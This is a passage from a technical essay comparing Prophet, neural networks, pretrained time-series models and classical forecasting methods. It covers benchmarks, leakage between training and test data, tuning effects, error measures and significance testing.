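That is more than 300 weights for every month of data. Stopping training early limits how closely a network fits the training data, so the number of weights alone does not determine the error. But many different settings of the weights will fit 58 points equally well, which leaves little basis for choosing among them.

### Air pollution in northern Nigeria

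*When Simpler Wins* (Balogun and Zakari, 2025) compared Prophet with an LSTM on monthly pollutant averages from 2018 to 2023 for 19 state capitals. Both models were trained on the first 80% of the data, about 58 months. The LSTM had one or two layers of 64 to 128 cells and took pollutant levels and weather as inputs, while Prophet received only the pollutant it was forecasting. The results cover carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and sulphate in six states, or 18 comparisons.

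The two models have the same RMSE to three figures in all 12 results for Jigawa, Katsina, Kano and Zamfara. The other six of the 18 results come from Kaduna and Sokoto, and each model has the lower RMSE in three of them. Carbon monoxide errors below are in units of 10⁻⁸ and the others in units of 10⁻¹⁰.

| Pollutant and state | LSTM | Prophet | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide, Kaduna | 3.82 | 2.21 | Prophet |
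| Carbon monoxide, Sokoto | 1.21 | 1.73 | LSTM |
| Sulphur dioxide, Kaduna | 1.63 | 1.28 | Prophet |
| Sulphur dioxide, Sokoto | 0.63 | 0.58 | Prophet |
| Sulphate, Kaduna | 1.50 | 1.88 | LSTM |
| Sulphate, Sokoto | 1.19 | 1.45 | LSTM |

Two such different models should not have identical errors 12 times. A mistake in the code or the tables seems more likely than matching forecasts, because Balogun and Zakari describe Prophet's forecasts as smoother than the LSTM's, and forecasts that visibly differ should have different errors. Matching forecasts remain possible because they also describe the readings as very low or nearly constant in many places, and both models might forecast the same constant on a constant series.

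The LSTM's carbon monoxide error in Sokoto was 30% lower than Prophet's, but Balogun and Zakari describe it as slightly higher and blame sparse data. They say in one passage that they chose the six states because their data were relatively available, and in another because they were relatively unavailable. They also turned on Prophet's weekly cycle, although a monthly average has no day of the week, so the six extra weights could fit only noise.

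Three wins each in two states, over one test period of about 14 months, are almost no evidence that simpler models win. The study also lacks a naive benchmark, and on nearly constant series, repeating the last value might have done as well as both models.

### Pooling many series

A company with 58 months of data per customer may have thousands of customers. A global model learns one set of weights from all of them. It usually divides each series by its own average, so that large and small customers are on the same scale. Then it cuts each series into training examples, such as 12 months of history and the month that follows. A 58-month series supplies 46 of these examples, so 1,000 series supply 46,000.

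The series should react to their own past in similar ways, though their levels and trends can differ. If half of any sudden rise usually disappears the next month, a network can learn this from all the customers together, but it will then forecast poorly for a customer whose rises last. The 46,000 examples are also not independent, since neighbouring ones overlap and a recession affects every customer at once.

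Additive models can pool data across series too. For example, fifty bakery branches could share one weekly curve while each keeps its own level. Prophet, however, fits every series separately.

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* also tested Prophet and several pretrained models, in addition to N-HiTS and exponential smoothing, whose results appeared earlier. Its data cover 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace, each with 13 to 67 months of history. The models forecast the next six months from eight origins. DeepAR is a global recurrent network that outputs a probability distribution.

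| Method | How it learns | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5 | Pretrained | 0.926 |
| N-HiTS | Global network | 0.929 |
| Moirai 2.0 | Pretrained | 0.929 |
| DeepAR | Global network | 0.932 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.947 |
| Three-month weighted average | One series | 0.988 |
| LightGBM | Global boosted trees | 1.002 |
| Automated exponential smoothing | One series | 1.035 |
| Straight-line trend | One series | 1.063 |
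| Seasonal naive | One series | 1.235 |
| Prophet | One series | 1.426 |

Prophet ranked last of the 25 methods in the study, with an error 54% above that of TimesFM 2.5 and 15% above that of the seasonal naive forecast. Prophet and the two global networks produced no forecast in about a tenth of cases because they needed more history. LightGBM pooled data across series but was still slightly less accurate than a weighted average of recent months.

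The five lowest-ranked methods all impose a yearly pattern on the forecast. The straight line, which has no yearly pattern, was far more accurate than Prophet. Most of these customers buy irregularly, and the median customer's spending changes by 32% in a typical month, so a yearly curve fitted to a few years of data probably captured mostly noise. Short histories favour strong assumptions, but the useful assumption here was that next month will resemble the last few. Prophet fits a trend and a yearly cycle, which makes it fairly complex for such data.

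The total for the whole market was much smoother. On that single series, forecasting each month from its value a year earlier, adjusted for recent growth, ranked second of 19 methods, and no method was significantly better. Prophet might also do better on totals like this one.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

Two competitions made global models respectable among forecasters. Slawek Smyl won the 2018 M4 competition with a hybrid that fits exponential smoothing to each series and trains a recurrent network across many. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) rescored the published 18-month forecasts for 1,000 of M4's monthly series. The measure is again M4's OWA.

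| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| Learned combination of classical methods (second in M4) | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid (first in M4) | 0.848 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Average of three exponential smoothing methods | 0.911 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive | 1.000 |

Smyl's hybrid was 15% better than the naive forecast but only 7% better than a simple average of smoothing methods. The runner-up did slightly better on this sample, where most series are long (the median is 281 months).

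The M5 competition in 2020 used daily sales for 30,490 product-store combinations from ten Walmart stores. Most of the leading entries used boosted trees. According to *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, the best entries beat the benchmarks by the most on aggregated sales and by only a few percent on individual products. The same paper reran part of the problem with monthly totals and found that damped exponential smoothing was the most accurate of 12 methods for individual products, narrowly ahead of TimesFM 2.5.

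### Forecasting without fitting

A pretrained forecaster extends pooling to series from entirely different sources. Google released TimesFM-3 in August 2026, after training it on more than a trillion data points. These include Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series. As Ebrahim and colleagues describe it, the model handles a new series as follows:

1. It rescales the history using the history's own statistics.
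2. It cuts the history into patches of 32 steps. Two years of monthly data fill only part of one patch.
3. The patches pass through 20 transformer layers, whose roughly 330 million weights stay fixed.
4. The model outputs nine quantiles for every future step at once and uses the median as its forecast.
5. It converts the results back to the original units.

The pretrained model takes the history as input, like the lags in an autoregression, and fits no weights to it. So the ratio of weights to data points does not matter in the same way as it does for the Nigerian LSTM.

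How well a pretrained model forecasts a new series depends on whether its training data resemble that series. To train Chronos-2, a smaller Amazon model with 120 million weights, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026, *Chronos-2*) generated many artificial series by adding random trends and seasonal patterns together, and others from random autoregressions and exponential smoothing processes. Training on such series gives the network a kind of prior. This prior is spread across the model's weights, whereas Taylor and Letham wrote Prophet's prior as a formula that an analyst can read and change.

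Some pretrained models also accept external variables. Chronos-2 alternates between attention across times within a series and attention across series at the same time. To forecast cake sales with planned discounts, the user supplies past sales, past discounts and future discounts. Chronos-2 marks the future sales as missing and infers from the history how sales respond to discounts. TimesFM 2.5 more simply adds a linear regression on the external variables, fitted when the user requests a forecast.

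TabPFN-TS is the closest of these models to Prophet. Like Prophet, it treats forecasting as a regression on calendar and seasonal features, but it uses a pretrained network instead of a sum of fitted curves. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that a version trained only on general tables, with no extra training on time series, ranked sixth of 29 methods on a major forecasting benchmark.

External variables help on average but not always. In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) ran their pretrained model, t0-alpha, with and without external variables on 30 tasks where the future values of those variables were known. For daily sales at a German drugstore chain, including promotions, holidays and opening days cut the quantile loss by 43%. On 11 of the 30 tasks, however, the variables made the forecasts worse, by up to 15%.

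### Benchmark standings

GIFT-Eval has 97 forecasting tasks, mostly with a single variable. Of the 100 tasks in fev-bench, 46 have external variables. TIME has 98 tasks that use newer data, recorded between 2020 and 2025. The table shows how much lower the error of four pretrained models was than that of the seasonal naive forecast, using figures Meyer and colleagues published in September 2026. The fev-bench column uses quantile loss, which also scores the spread of the forecast, so its percentages can't be compared with those in the other two columns.

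| Model | GIFT-Eval, MASE | TIME, MASE | fev-bench, quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 33% | 36% | 49% |
| t0-beta | 31% | 34% | 47% |
| Chronos-2 | 30% | 34% | 47% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 30% | 33% | 42% |

TimesFM-3 leads on all three, but by much less than any of the four leads the seasonal naive forecast.

The seasonal naive forecast is easy to beat. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) also tested automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and an ensemble of statistical methods. The ensemble's MASE was 16% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, compared with 24% lower for CatBoost (a boosted-tree program) and 36% lower for Chronos-2. Chronos-2's MASE was therefore about 23% lower than the ensemble's and 15% lower than CatBoost's. A review, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), likewise found that three pretrained models beat every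 statistical and neural baseline in a snapshot of GIFT-Eval.

Many of these tasks have horizons longer than a day or a week. On fev-bench, a typical hourly energy task runs for 168 steps and a daily retail task for 30. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides the results for GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks into eight categories. In every category, TimesFM-3's error was 30–49% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and Chronos-2's was 29–48% lower. A straight-line trend was worse than the seasonal naive forecast in all eight.

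The baselines that Shchur and colleagues list do not include Prophet or any other trend-and-season regression. The GIFT-Eval and TIME rankings above contain only pretrained models and the seasonal naive forecast. These benchmarks show that the newest networks beat automatic statistical methods on average, but they do not compare those networks with an additive forecaster.

### When the model has seen the test

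A pretrained model may have trained on the same series that a benchmark uses to test it. Ebrahim and colleagues cite an audit of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

GIFT-Eval relies on developers to disclose any overlap. On fev-bench, developers must report each task whose data they trained on, and the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. This affected 10% of tasks for TimesFM 2.5 and 28% for Moirai 2.0. When Shchur and colleagues excluded Moirai 2.0 and the ten tasks with reported overlap for any other model, the ranking of the remaining models did not change. But the rule works only if developers know what is in their training data and report it honestly.

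Newer test data protect better against leakage. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls for test periods that begin after all training data end, because a model that was not trained on a series may still have been trained on related ones from the same months. For example, ice-cream sales for July 2023 can help a model predict lemonade sales for that month.

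Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect on forecasts of daily rainfall. They compared the original Chronos models' performance on American rain gauges in their training data with their performance on nearby gauges outside it, over the same years. The models did no better on the gauges they had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each gauge was to forecast, Yang and colleagues put the largest plausible advantage at 5.2% of the models' training loss, or 5.7% if neighbouring gauges share storms.

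They also added copies of series to the training data of six models. Five of the models forecast a copied series measurably better only after training on it between 8 and 80 times, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. Chronos's original training had included each day of the rainfall records only about once.

A 5% advantage could reorder the leading models in the table, but it would explain little of their lead over the seasonal naive forecast. However, the measurement covers one kind of data and one family of models, and a percentage of training loss does not convert directly into MASE. Private, simulated and newly recorded series give more reliable comparisons. The marketplace data on which Prophet ranked last were private, so no pretrained model could have trained on them.

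### Two years of monthly data

Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24, 48, 96 or 200 points each, and forecast the next 12 steps. TimesFM-3 could not have seen these series before. The classical methods received the correct length of the seasonal cycle, while TimesFM-3 received only the series values.

With only two yearly cycles of history, automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing forecast seasonal data poorly. On series generated by a seasonal exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. The right family of models was available, but the automatic method selected a non-seasonal version every time because two cycles were too few to justify the extra parameters. The seasonal naive forecast did well because it assumed a 12-month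 cycle and estimated nothing.

Default Prophet would probably fail in the same way. Twenty-four monthly dates span only 23 months, just short of the two years Prophet needs to turn on the yearly cycle by default. An analyst who knows that the business is seasonal can turn it on manually, but because Prophet's prior on the seasonal weights is weak, each month's estimated effect would then depend on about two noisy values.

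Longer histories reversed the result on one process, a seasonal ARIMA. With at least four cycles of data, automatic ARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's.

Real series show the same dependence on length, though less strongly. Ebrahim and colleagues cut the 1,000 M4 series to their most recent months and forecast the official test period again. The table shows the MASE.

| Method | Last 24 months | Last 48 months | Full history |
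|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.087 | 0.952 | 0.917 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.929 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.966 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3's lead over automatic ARIMA was 11% with 24 months of data, 6% with 48 months and 1% with the full history. Pretraining helped most when data were scarcest, contrary to what one would expect from the parameter counts at the start of this section. With four years of data, a plain average of classical methods caught up. Some of these models may have been trained on the M4 series, so the small gaps deserve little weight.

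On newer data, the pretrained models did not outperform automatic ARIMA. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after the documented end of TimesFM-3's training data. ARIMA had a MASE of 0.540, compared with 0.556 for TiRex and 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference between ARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. Each series had 240 months of history, so the test provides little evidence about short series.

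Chronos-2 can also pool related series when it forecasts. Ansari and colleagues forecast 110 components of German consumer prices 3 and 12 months ahead. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing when it forecast each component separately, but significantly more accurate than both when it received related products together, such as all foods.

Whether a history is short also depends on the time between observations. When Meyer and colleagues cut t0-alpha's input to 64 points, its error rose by 42% on hourly series but by only 3.7% on series sampled daily or less often. Sixty-four hours contain fewer than three daily cycles and no full weekly cycle, while 64 days contain nine full weekly cycles.

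### What remains of the small-data advantage

An additive model has an advantage over a network trained from scratch because it does not have to discover trends and seasons in 58 data points. A pretrained network does not have to either, so a short history is no longer a good reason to expect better accuracy from an additive model. The evidence for this is fairly good for automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing on monthly series. For Prophet, the evidence comes mainly from the marketplace data, where even a three-month average beat Prophet. None of these studies tested Silverkite or an electricity-style GAM on short series.

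Prophet no longer has a clear speed advantage. Chronos-2 forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics card, less than the time given earlier for refitting Prophet to one series from scratch. It also runs on an ordinary processor. Licensing can matter more than speed, since TimesFM-3's weights are not licensed for commercial use.

An additive model can be competitive when most of the useful information lies outside the recent history. At the new solar installations described earlier, for example, Prophet matched the best pretrained models until real measurements were available. When Longarini and colleagues repeated the test with a second simulator, Chronos-2's error without any measurements was only 2% below Prophet's.

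An analyst may also know about something with no precedent in the data. If the bakery is about to open on Sundays for the first time, neither model can learn the Sunday effect from the bakery's past sales. The owner can use another branch's sales to estimate an effect of 10 cakes and add it to an additive forecast. The owner could also add 10 cakes to a forecast from Chronos-2, but it is easier to check in an additive model that the Sunday component does not already include them.

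## Baselines, tuning and test design

Prophet ranked last of 25 methods on the marketplace data but matched the best pretrained forecasters at the new solar installations. Differences in the data explain part of this contrast. But the researcher also decides which models to tune, how often to give them new data and how to score them, and any of these decisions can change which model ranks first.

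### Default and tuned settings

Default settings favour the method that needs the least configuration. For example, *Merlion* (2021), which introduced Salesforce's forecasting library, compares three methods on the 414 hourly series of the M4 competition, first with default settings and then with software that detects the seasonal cycle and tunes the model automatically. The table gives the mean and median symmetric MAPE over the series, in percent. This measure divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast.

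| Method | Default, mean | Tuned, mean | Default, median | Tuned, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 18.1 | 16.5 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Exponential smoothing | 43.0 | 19.2 | 19.9 | 5.3 |
| ARIMA | 33.5 | 13.6 | 19.3 | 4.7 |

Prophet's mean error was 46% below ARIMA's with default settings, but ARIMA's was 17% below Prophet's after tuning. Prophet looks for a daily cycle automatically, while the other two methods probably had no seasonal terms until the software found the cycle. The default-settings comparison is therefore mostly between a seasonal model and two non-seasonal ones. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise published tests that use non-seasonal benchmarks on seasonal data.

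The ranking of models also depends on whether errors are summarized by the mean or the median. Tuned exponential smoothing had a higher mean error than tuned Prophet but a lower median error, probably because a few very bad forecasts raised its mean.

When an untuned method loses, the test is evidence only about its default settings, because better settings might have changed the result. A win by an untuned method over a tuned one is stronger evidence, because tuning would normally increase its lead.

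Tuning can also give an unfair advantage when the researcher chooses the settings by their test scores. Suppose ten versions of a network are equally accurate, and chance moves each one's measured error by about 3%. If these chance effects are independent, the best of the ten will look about 4.6% better than it really is. Researchers can avoid this by choosing settings on a validation period, which falls between the training and test periods.

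### Prophet on the M3 and M4 collections

*Merlion* also covers the rest of M4, which makes it one of the largest published tests of Prophet. The table shows the mean symmetric MAPE with default settings. (The horizons are those of the competition; the paper appears to list them in reverse order.)

| M4 series | Number | Horizon | Prophet | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
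| Hourly | 414 | 48 hours | 18.1 | 43.0 | 33.5 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 days | 11.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 weeks | 20.0 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 months | 20.6 | 14.3 | 17.7 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 quarters | 24.5 | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 years | 30.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 |

Prophet had the highest error of the three in every group except the hourly series. On daily series, its error was almost four times that of exponential smoothing. With tuning, Prophet's error was 11.7% on the daily series and 20.0% on the weekly ones, so poor settings are not an obvious explanation, at least within the range the software searched. *Merlion* notes that many of these series have no well-defined seasonality. An error of only 3% over two weeks also suggests that the daily series change slowly, which favours methods that start from the latest values.

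Salesforce's automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing did best overall. Both are the developers' own products, but they are ordinary statistical methods, and the library also includes Prophet.

*Orbit* (Ng, Wang and colleagues at Uber, 2020) found a similar gap when comparing Prophet with a seasonal ARIMA model (SARIMA) and two of Uber's own variants of exponential smoothing. The errors are again symmetric MAPEs in percent, and the last column shows the better of Uber's two models on each dataset.

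| Data | Series | Horizon | Prophet | SARIMA | Uber's better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4, weekly | 359 | 13 weeks | 19.2 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| M3, monthly | 1,428 | 18 months | 19.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| Riders' first trips | 20 | 13 weeks | 12.1 | 11.0 | 10.6 |
| Drivers' first trips | 20 | 13 weeks | 27.4 | 20.7 | 20.5 |
| First food orders | 15 | 28 days | 30.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 |

Uber built the models that won on four of the five datasets, so its comparison of Prophet with SARIMA, neither of which it built, is more trustworthy. Ng and colleagues used one fixed SARIMA structure for every series, changing only the length of the cycle, and it still beat Prophet on all five datasets. They also gave Prophet seasonal settings as close as possible to those of their own models. The gap between Prophet and SARIMA on riders' first trips is small enough to be chance, since that dataset has only 20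 series. The gap on the M4 weekly series is too large for that, and Uber's figure for Prophet there (19.2%) is close to the one Salesforce obtained independently (20.0%).

These collections are not ideal tests of what Prophet was designed for. The M3 collection has 645 yearly, 756 quarterly, 1,428 monthly and 174 other series, according to *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing* (2024). As with the shop sales, Prophet's weekly and holiday components can contribute little to forecasts of monthly totals. M4's hourly series suit Prophet better, and it was at least competitive on them.

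The two tests provide good evidence that Prophet is less accurate than standard statistical methods on most kinds of series, but neither includes a neural network or a seasonal naive forecast.

### Refitting, updating and forecast origins

As Hewamalage and colleagues explain, forecasters usually refit exponential smoothing and ARIMA at every new origin. With machine-learning models, they more often feed in the new values and retrain only occasionally.

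Prophet can use new values only if it is refitted, so fitting every model once favours models with lags. As a result, NeuralProphet's benchmark compared one-step forecasts from lagged models with Prophet's forecasts of a whole test period. Refitting Prophet every week but training a network only once favours Prophet, although it still lost on the food prices.

Computing time gives researchers a reason to neglect Prophet. *Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice* reports that tuning and fitting Prophet took almost two days in the test on about 3,000 shops. The same procedure took 20 to 30 minutes for the statistical methods, which came from a faster library.

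With only one forecast origin, the choice of test period can decide the result, though it does not consistently favour either type of model. If the bakery's single test week contains Mother's Day, a model with a holiday component may win easily. With 52 weekly origins, that advantage affects only one of the test weeks. Because forecasts from neighbouring origins overlap, Taylor and Letham suggest spacing origins half a horizon apart, or every three or four days for a 7-day forecast.

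In M3 and M4, each series has one origin, but the thousands of series end on different dates. This makes the average less dependent on any one period, but it also creates leakage that helps global models. Suppose one shop's history ends in December 2007 and another's continues through 2009. A network trained on both can learn about the 2008 recession from the second shop's data before it forecasts the first shop's sales, whereas a local model such as Prophet is fitted only to the first shop's history.

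Other leaks come from preparing the data. If a researcher smooths the whole series before splitting it, the smoothed value for the last training day may include sales from the first test days. That favours whichever model receives the smoothed data. Using a whole day's average temperature in a forecast that staff need at 2 p.m. is also a leak, because the average includes the actual weather after 2 p.m.

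### Missing baselines

Leaving out the seasonal naive forecast makes all the other models look more useful, though it doesn't change their order. Suppose Prophet forecasts a bakery's cake sales with an MAE of 5 cakes, and a neural network has an MAE of 4. The network looks clearly better, but if repeating last week's sales gives an MAE of 3, the bakery should use neither model.

The plain naive forecast is just as necessary when a series behaves like a random walk, because no other model can truly beat it. A plot of one-step naive forecasts against the actual values can hide this, since one curve is the other shifted by a single step and the two look almost identical. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the eye judges the small horizontal distance between the curves, while the forecast error is the vertical distance.

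### Percentage errors near zero

Suppose the bakery sells 20 cakes on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 1 on Wednesday, when a snowstorm keeps customers at home. Forecast A is 18, 22 and 4. Forecast B is 15, 15 and 2.

| Measure | Forecast A | Forecast B | Lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2.3 cakes | 3.7 cakes | A |
| MAPE | 107% | 50% | B |
| Symmetric MAPE | 47% | 41% | B |
| Total error / total sales | 17% | 27% | A |

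Forecast A is much closer on both normal days, but its error of 3 cakes on Wednesday counts as 300%. That one day contributes 100 of the 107 points in its MAPE. The symmetric version caps each day's error at 200%, but it still ranks first the forecast that is worse for most purposes.

The last row is the weighted absolute percentage error. It divides the total absolute error across all days by total sales, so one quiet day has little influence. It is still undefined if the bakery sells nothing during the whole test period.

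MAPE therefore favours models that forecast low on quiet days, even if they are inaccurate on busy days. This can help or hurt an additive model, depending on how the competing models were trained. The symmetric MAPEs from M3 and M4 have the same weakness in principle, but it is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap on thousands of daily series.

### Peter Cotton's critique

In 2021 Peter Cotton, who runs a public leaderboard of forecasting software, published a widely cited critique of Prophet, which Data Science Central reprinted. While adding Prophet to a forecasting package, he had tried it on many live series, including hospital waiting times, road traffic and bond prices.

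The first test used waiting times recorded every 15 minutes. With about two days of history, Prophet's one-step forecasts were clearly worse than repeating the last value. Prophet began to beat that baseline at longer horizons, and its forecasts followed the series better when Cotton doubled the history.

Cotton's main objection is that Prophet extends patterns too confidently. In one series the last ten values fell from 69 to 35, and Prophet forecast 181 for the next. Cotton blames this partly on Prophet not using the last 20% of the data to estimate the trend, which is slightly inaccurate because the default only keeps changepoints out of that portion.

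Cotton also tested a simple safeguard:

1. Calculate the standard deviation of the last five values.
2. Set an upper limit a few standard deviations above the highest of them, and a similar lower limit.
3. If Prophet's forecast falls outside these limits, replace it with the average of the last three values.

For forecasts 50 steps ahead, the rule reduced RMSE by 25% in the cases where it replaced Prophet's forecast. Prophet's forecasts were furthest from recent values in those cases, so the average improvement over all forecasts would be smaller.

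In Cotton's broader comparison, exponential moving averages beat Prophet at every horizon from 1 to 34 steps, although their smoothing weights had not been fitted to the data. Cotton's method refits Prophet after every observation, so outdated information does not explain the loss. But each model received only 400 past values. At 15-minute intervals these cover about four days, which is too short for Prophet's default weekly cycle. The results are strong evidence against using default Prophet on short, high-frequency series, but weaker evidence about daily sales with several years of history.

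Cotton also reviews earlier comparisons and finds that Prophet's wins mostly come from tests with one or two series, often against ARIMA alone. Cotton quotes a larger test on M3 by Nikolaos Kourentzes, in which Prophet's MASE was 16–44% higher than that of exponential smoothing. However, Cotton is wrong that Prophet's original paper contains no comparison, since it includes the test on Facebook events.

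### How Prophet's authors meant people to use it

Sean Taylor, one of Prophet's two creators, largely agreed with Cotton's criticisms in a tweet, according to *Forecasting Benchmarks and Practice*. In the original Prophet paper, Taylor and Letham recommend simulating forecasts from past dates and comparing them with simple baselines, such as the last value and the historical average. Software then flags the series with large errors for an analyst.

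If Prophet does much worse than the baselines, the analyst should adjust its trend or seasonality. If every method misses the same date, that date may be an outlier to remove. A sudden rise in error from one origin to the next suggests that the series itself has changed. Taylor and Letham accept that this process may show a different model is needed.

A test of default Prophet leaves out the analyst, so it does not measure the whole process Taylor and Letham describe. But they also say that the model often works well with default parameters, and many people use it that way. Testing the defaults is a fair check of that claim. Their process is also less practical for one-step-ahead forecasts if repeating the last value beats Prophet on most series, because the software will then send most of them to the analyst.

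### A network study with an untuned Prophet

*Time Series Network Utilization KPI Forecasting Using Advanced AI/ML Models* (Gadhe, Saini and colleagues, July 2026) shows how several of these problems can occur together. The study forecast traffic on four network interfaces, recorded every 15 minutes. It used between 1,000 and 50,000 observations, training on the first 70% and testing on the rest. The table shows Prophet's MAPE in percent.

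| Observations | Test period | Interface 1 | Interface 2 | Interface 3 | Interface 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 days | 20 | 26 | 25 | 21 |
| 2,000 | 6 days | 8 | 12 | 26 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 16 days | 8 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 31 days | 22 | 13 | 31 | 95 |
| 20,000 | 63 days | 51 | 38 | 251 | 29 |
| 40,000 | 125 days | 66 | 65 | 22 | 54 |
| 50,000 | 156 days | 18 | 20 | 25 | 76 |

A random forest had a MAPE below 5% in all but one of the same 28 runs, and a standard LSTM stayed below 6% in all but one. Gadhe and colleagues left Prophet at its defaults and concluded that it needs tuning. But they also left the random forest at its defaults, so a lack of tuning cannot fully explain Prophet's results.

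The models were probably tested on different forecasting tasks. The LSTMs and the random forest predicted the next value, 15 minutes ahead, from a short sequence of recent ones. Prophet appears to have forecast the whole test period from a single fit, which at the largest sample size meant up to 156 days ahead. Tuning Prophet's ordinary settings would not have given it the latest readings.

The changing test period also makes the effect of sample size hard to interpret. Prophet's average error fell as the sample grew to 5,000 observations, perhaps because the training data then covered several weeks and Prophet could estimate a weekly cycle. The error rose with larger samples, but the test period also grew from 16 days to 63, so the rise may be due to forecasting much further ahead rather than to the longer history.

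The 251% error probably arises because MAPE inflates errors when actual values are close to zero. In the same run, the random forest's MAPE rose to 32%, although its forecasts accounted for 99% of the variance. On Interface 1, with the same number of observations, Prophet's MAPE was only 51%, but its RMSE, scaled by the spread of the data, was higher (153%) than in this run (112%).

Some of the reported results also contradict each other. On Interface 4 with 40,000 observations, Prophet reportedly explains 94% of the variance, yet its scaled RMSE is 107%, which would mean its forecasts were worse than a constant. The comparison also lacks a naive benchmark. Repeating the traffic from 15 minutes earlier might well have matched the networks.

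The study therefore shows that default Prophet, fitted once, is a poor substitute for a model that sees the latest traffic, but it cannot show how a tuned Prophet, refitted daily, would compare with an LSTM at the same horizon.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Even a well-designed comparison may produce a gap by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test asks whether two sets of forecasts have the same expected loss. The loss L is the penalty for an error, such as its absolute value or its square. For each forecast date t, the test takes the difference

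d(t) = L(error of model 1) − L(error of model 2)

It then divides the average difference by an estimate of how much that average varies by chance:

DM = average of d / √(V/n), where V = γ₀ + 2·(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_(h−1))

Here n is the number of forecasts at horizon h, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k steps apart. If the two models are equally accurate and n is large, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe DM as essentially a robust t-statistic and say it is popular because it is simple and works with many kinds of loss.

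Suppose the bakery compares 100 next-day forecasts from two models. Model 1's absolute error is 0.3 cakes larger on average, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. Then DM = 0.3 / (1.5/√100) = 2.0, which is just significant.

Now suppose the same figures come from daily forecasts made seven days ahead. Forecasts made on consecutive days share six of their seven days of unpredictable changes, so their errors tend to be similar. If the correlation between the differences falls evenly from 6/7 for forecasts one day apart to 1/7 for those six days apart, V is seven times γ₀ and DM drops to 0.76. The 100 forecasts contain about as much information as 14 independent ones. A researcher who leaves out the covariances would wrongly report a significant result.

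Those covariances are hard to estimate from few forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the estimate of V is often negative for forecasts several steps ahead, which makes the formula unusable. One of the remedies they examine is an estimator that always gives a positive V.

When a model is compared with five rivals, one of them may look significantly different by luck, so a researcher should use a stricter threshold, such as 1% for each comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that in tests that rank many methods at once, adding several poor methods can make it harder to detect differences between the good ones.

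The Diebold-Mariano test compares forecasts, not the models behind them. Diebold stresses this in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* and argues that methods using the full sample are simpler and more convincing for choosing between models. That advice is hard to follow when one model is a neural network. Full-sample criteria usually penalise a model for its number of parameters, which Hewamalage and colleagues note is a poor guide to the complexity of a machine-learning model. Often the models can only be compared on later data, and the result applies only to the versions, settings and period tested.

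### A protocol for a fair short-horizon comparison

1. Set the horizon, the length of each step and the time of day when the forecast is due. Use only data that would be available then, including archived weather forecasts instead of the actual weather.
2. Include the naive and seasonal naive forecasts, exponential smoothing or ARIMA with the correct cycle, and boosted trees with lags.
3. Test the additive model both with and without recent values. This separates the benefit of lags from the benefit of a neural network.
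4. Give all the main models the same inputs and a similar amount of tuning on a validation period. Train each network from several random starts.
5. Forecast from many origins, covering a full year if yearly cycles or holidays matter. Refit and update each model as often as its users would in practice.
6. Choose one main measure in advance. MAE or RMSE works for a single series and MASE for series of different sizes. Report each step of the horizon separately, and avoid MAPE if any values are near zero.
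7. Apply the Diebold–Mariano test at each horizon, with the covariance terms and a correction for multiple comparisons.
8. Report the size of the gap in units that matter to the user, such as unsold cakes or the cost of electricity, along with the time needed to run each model.

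## Reading the components: what an additive forecast explains

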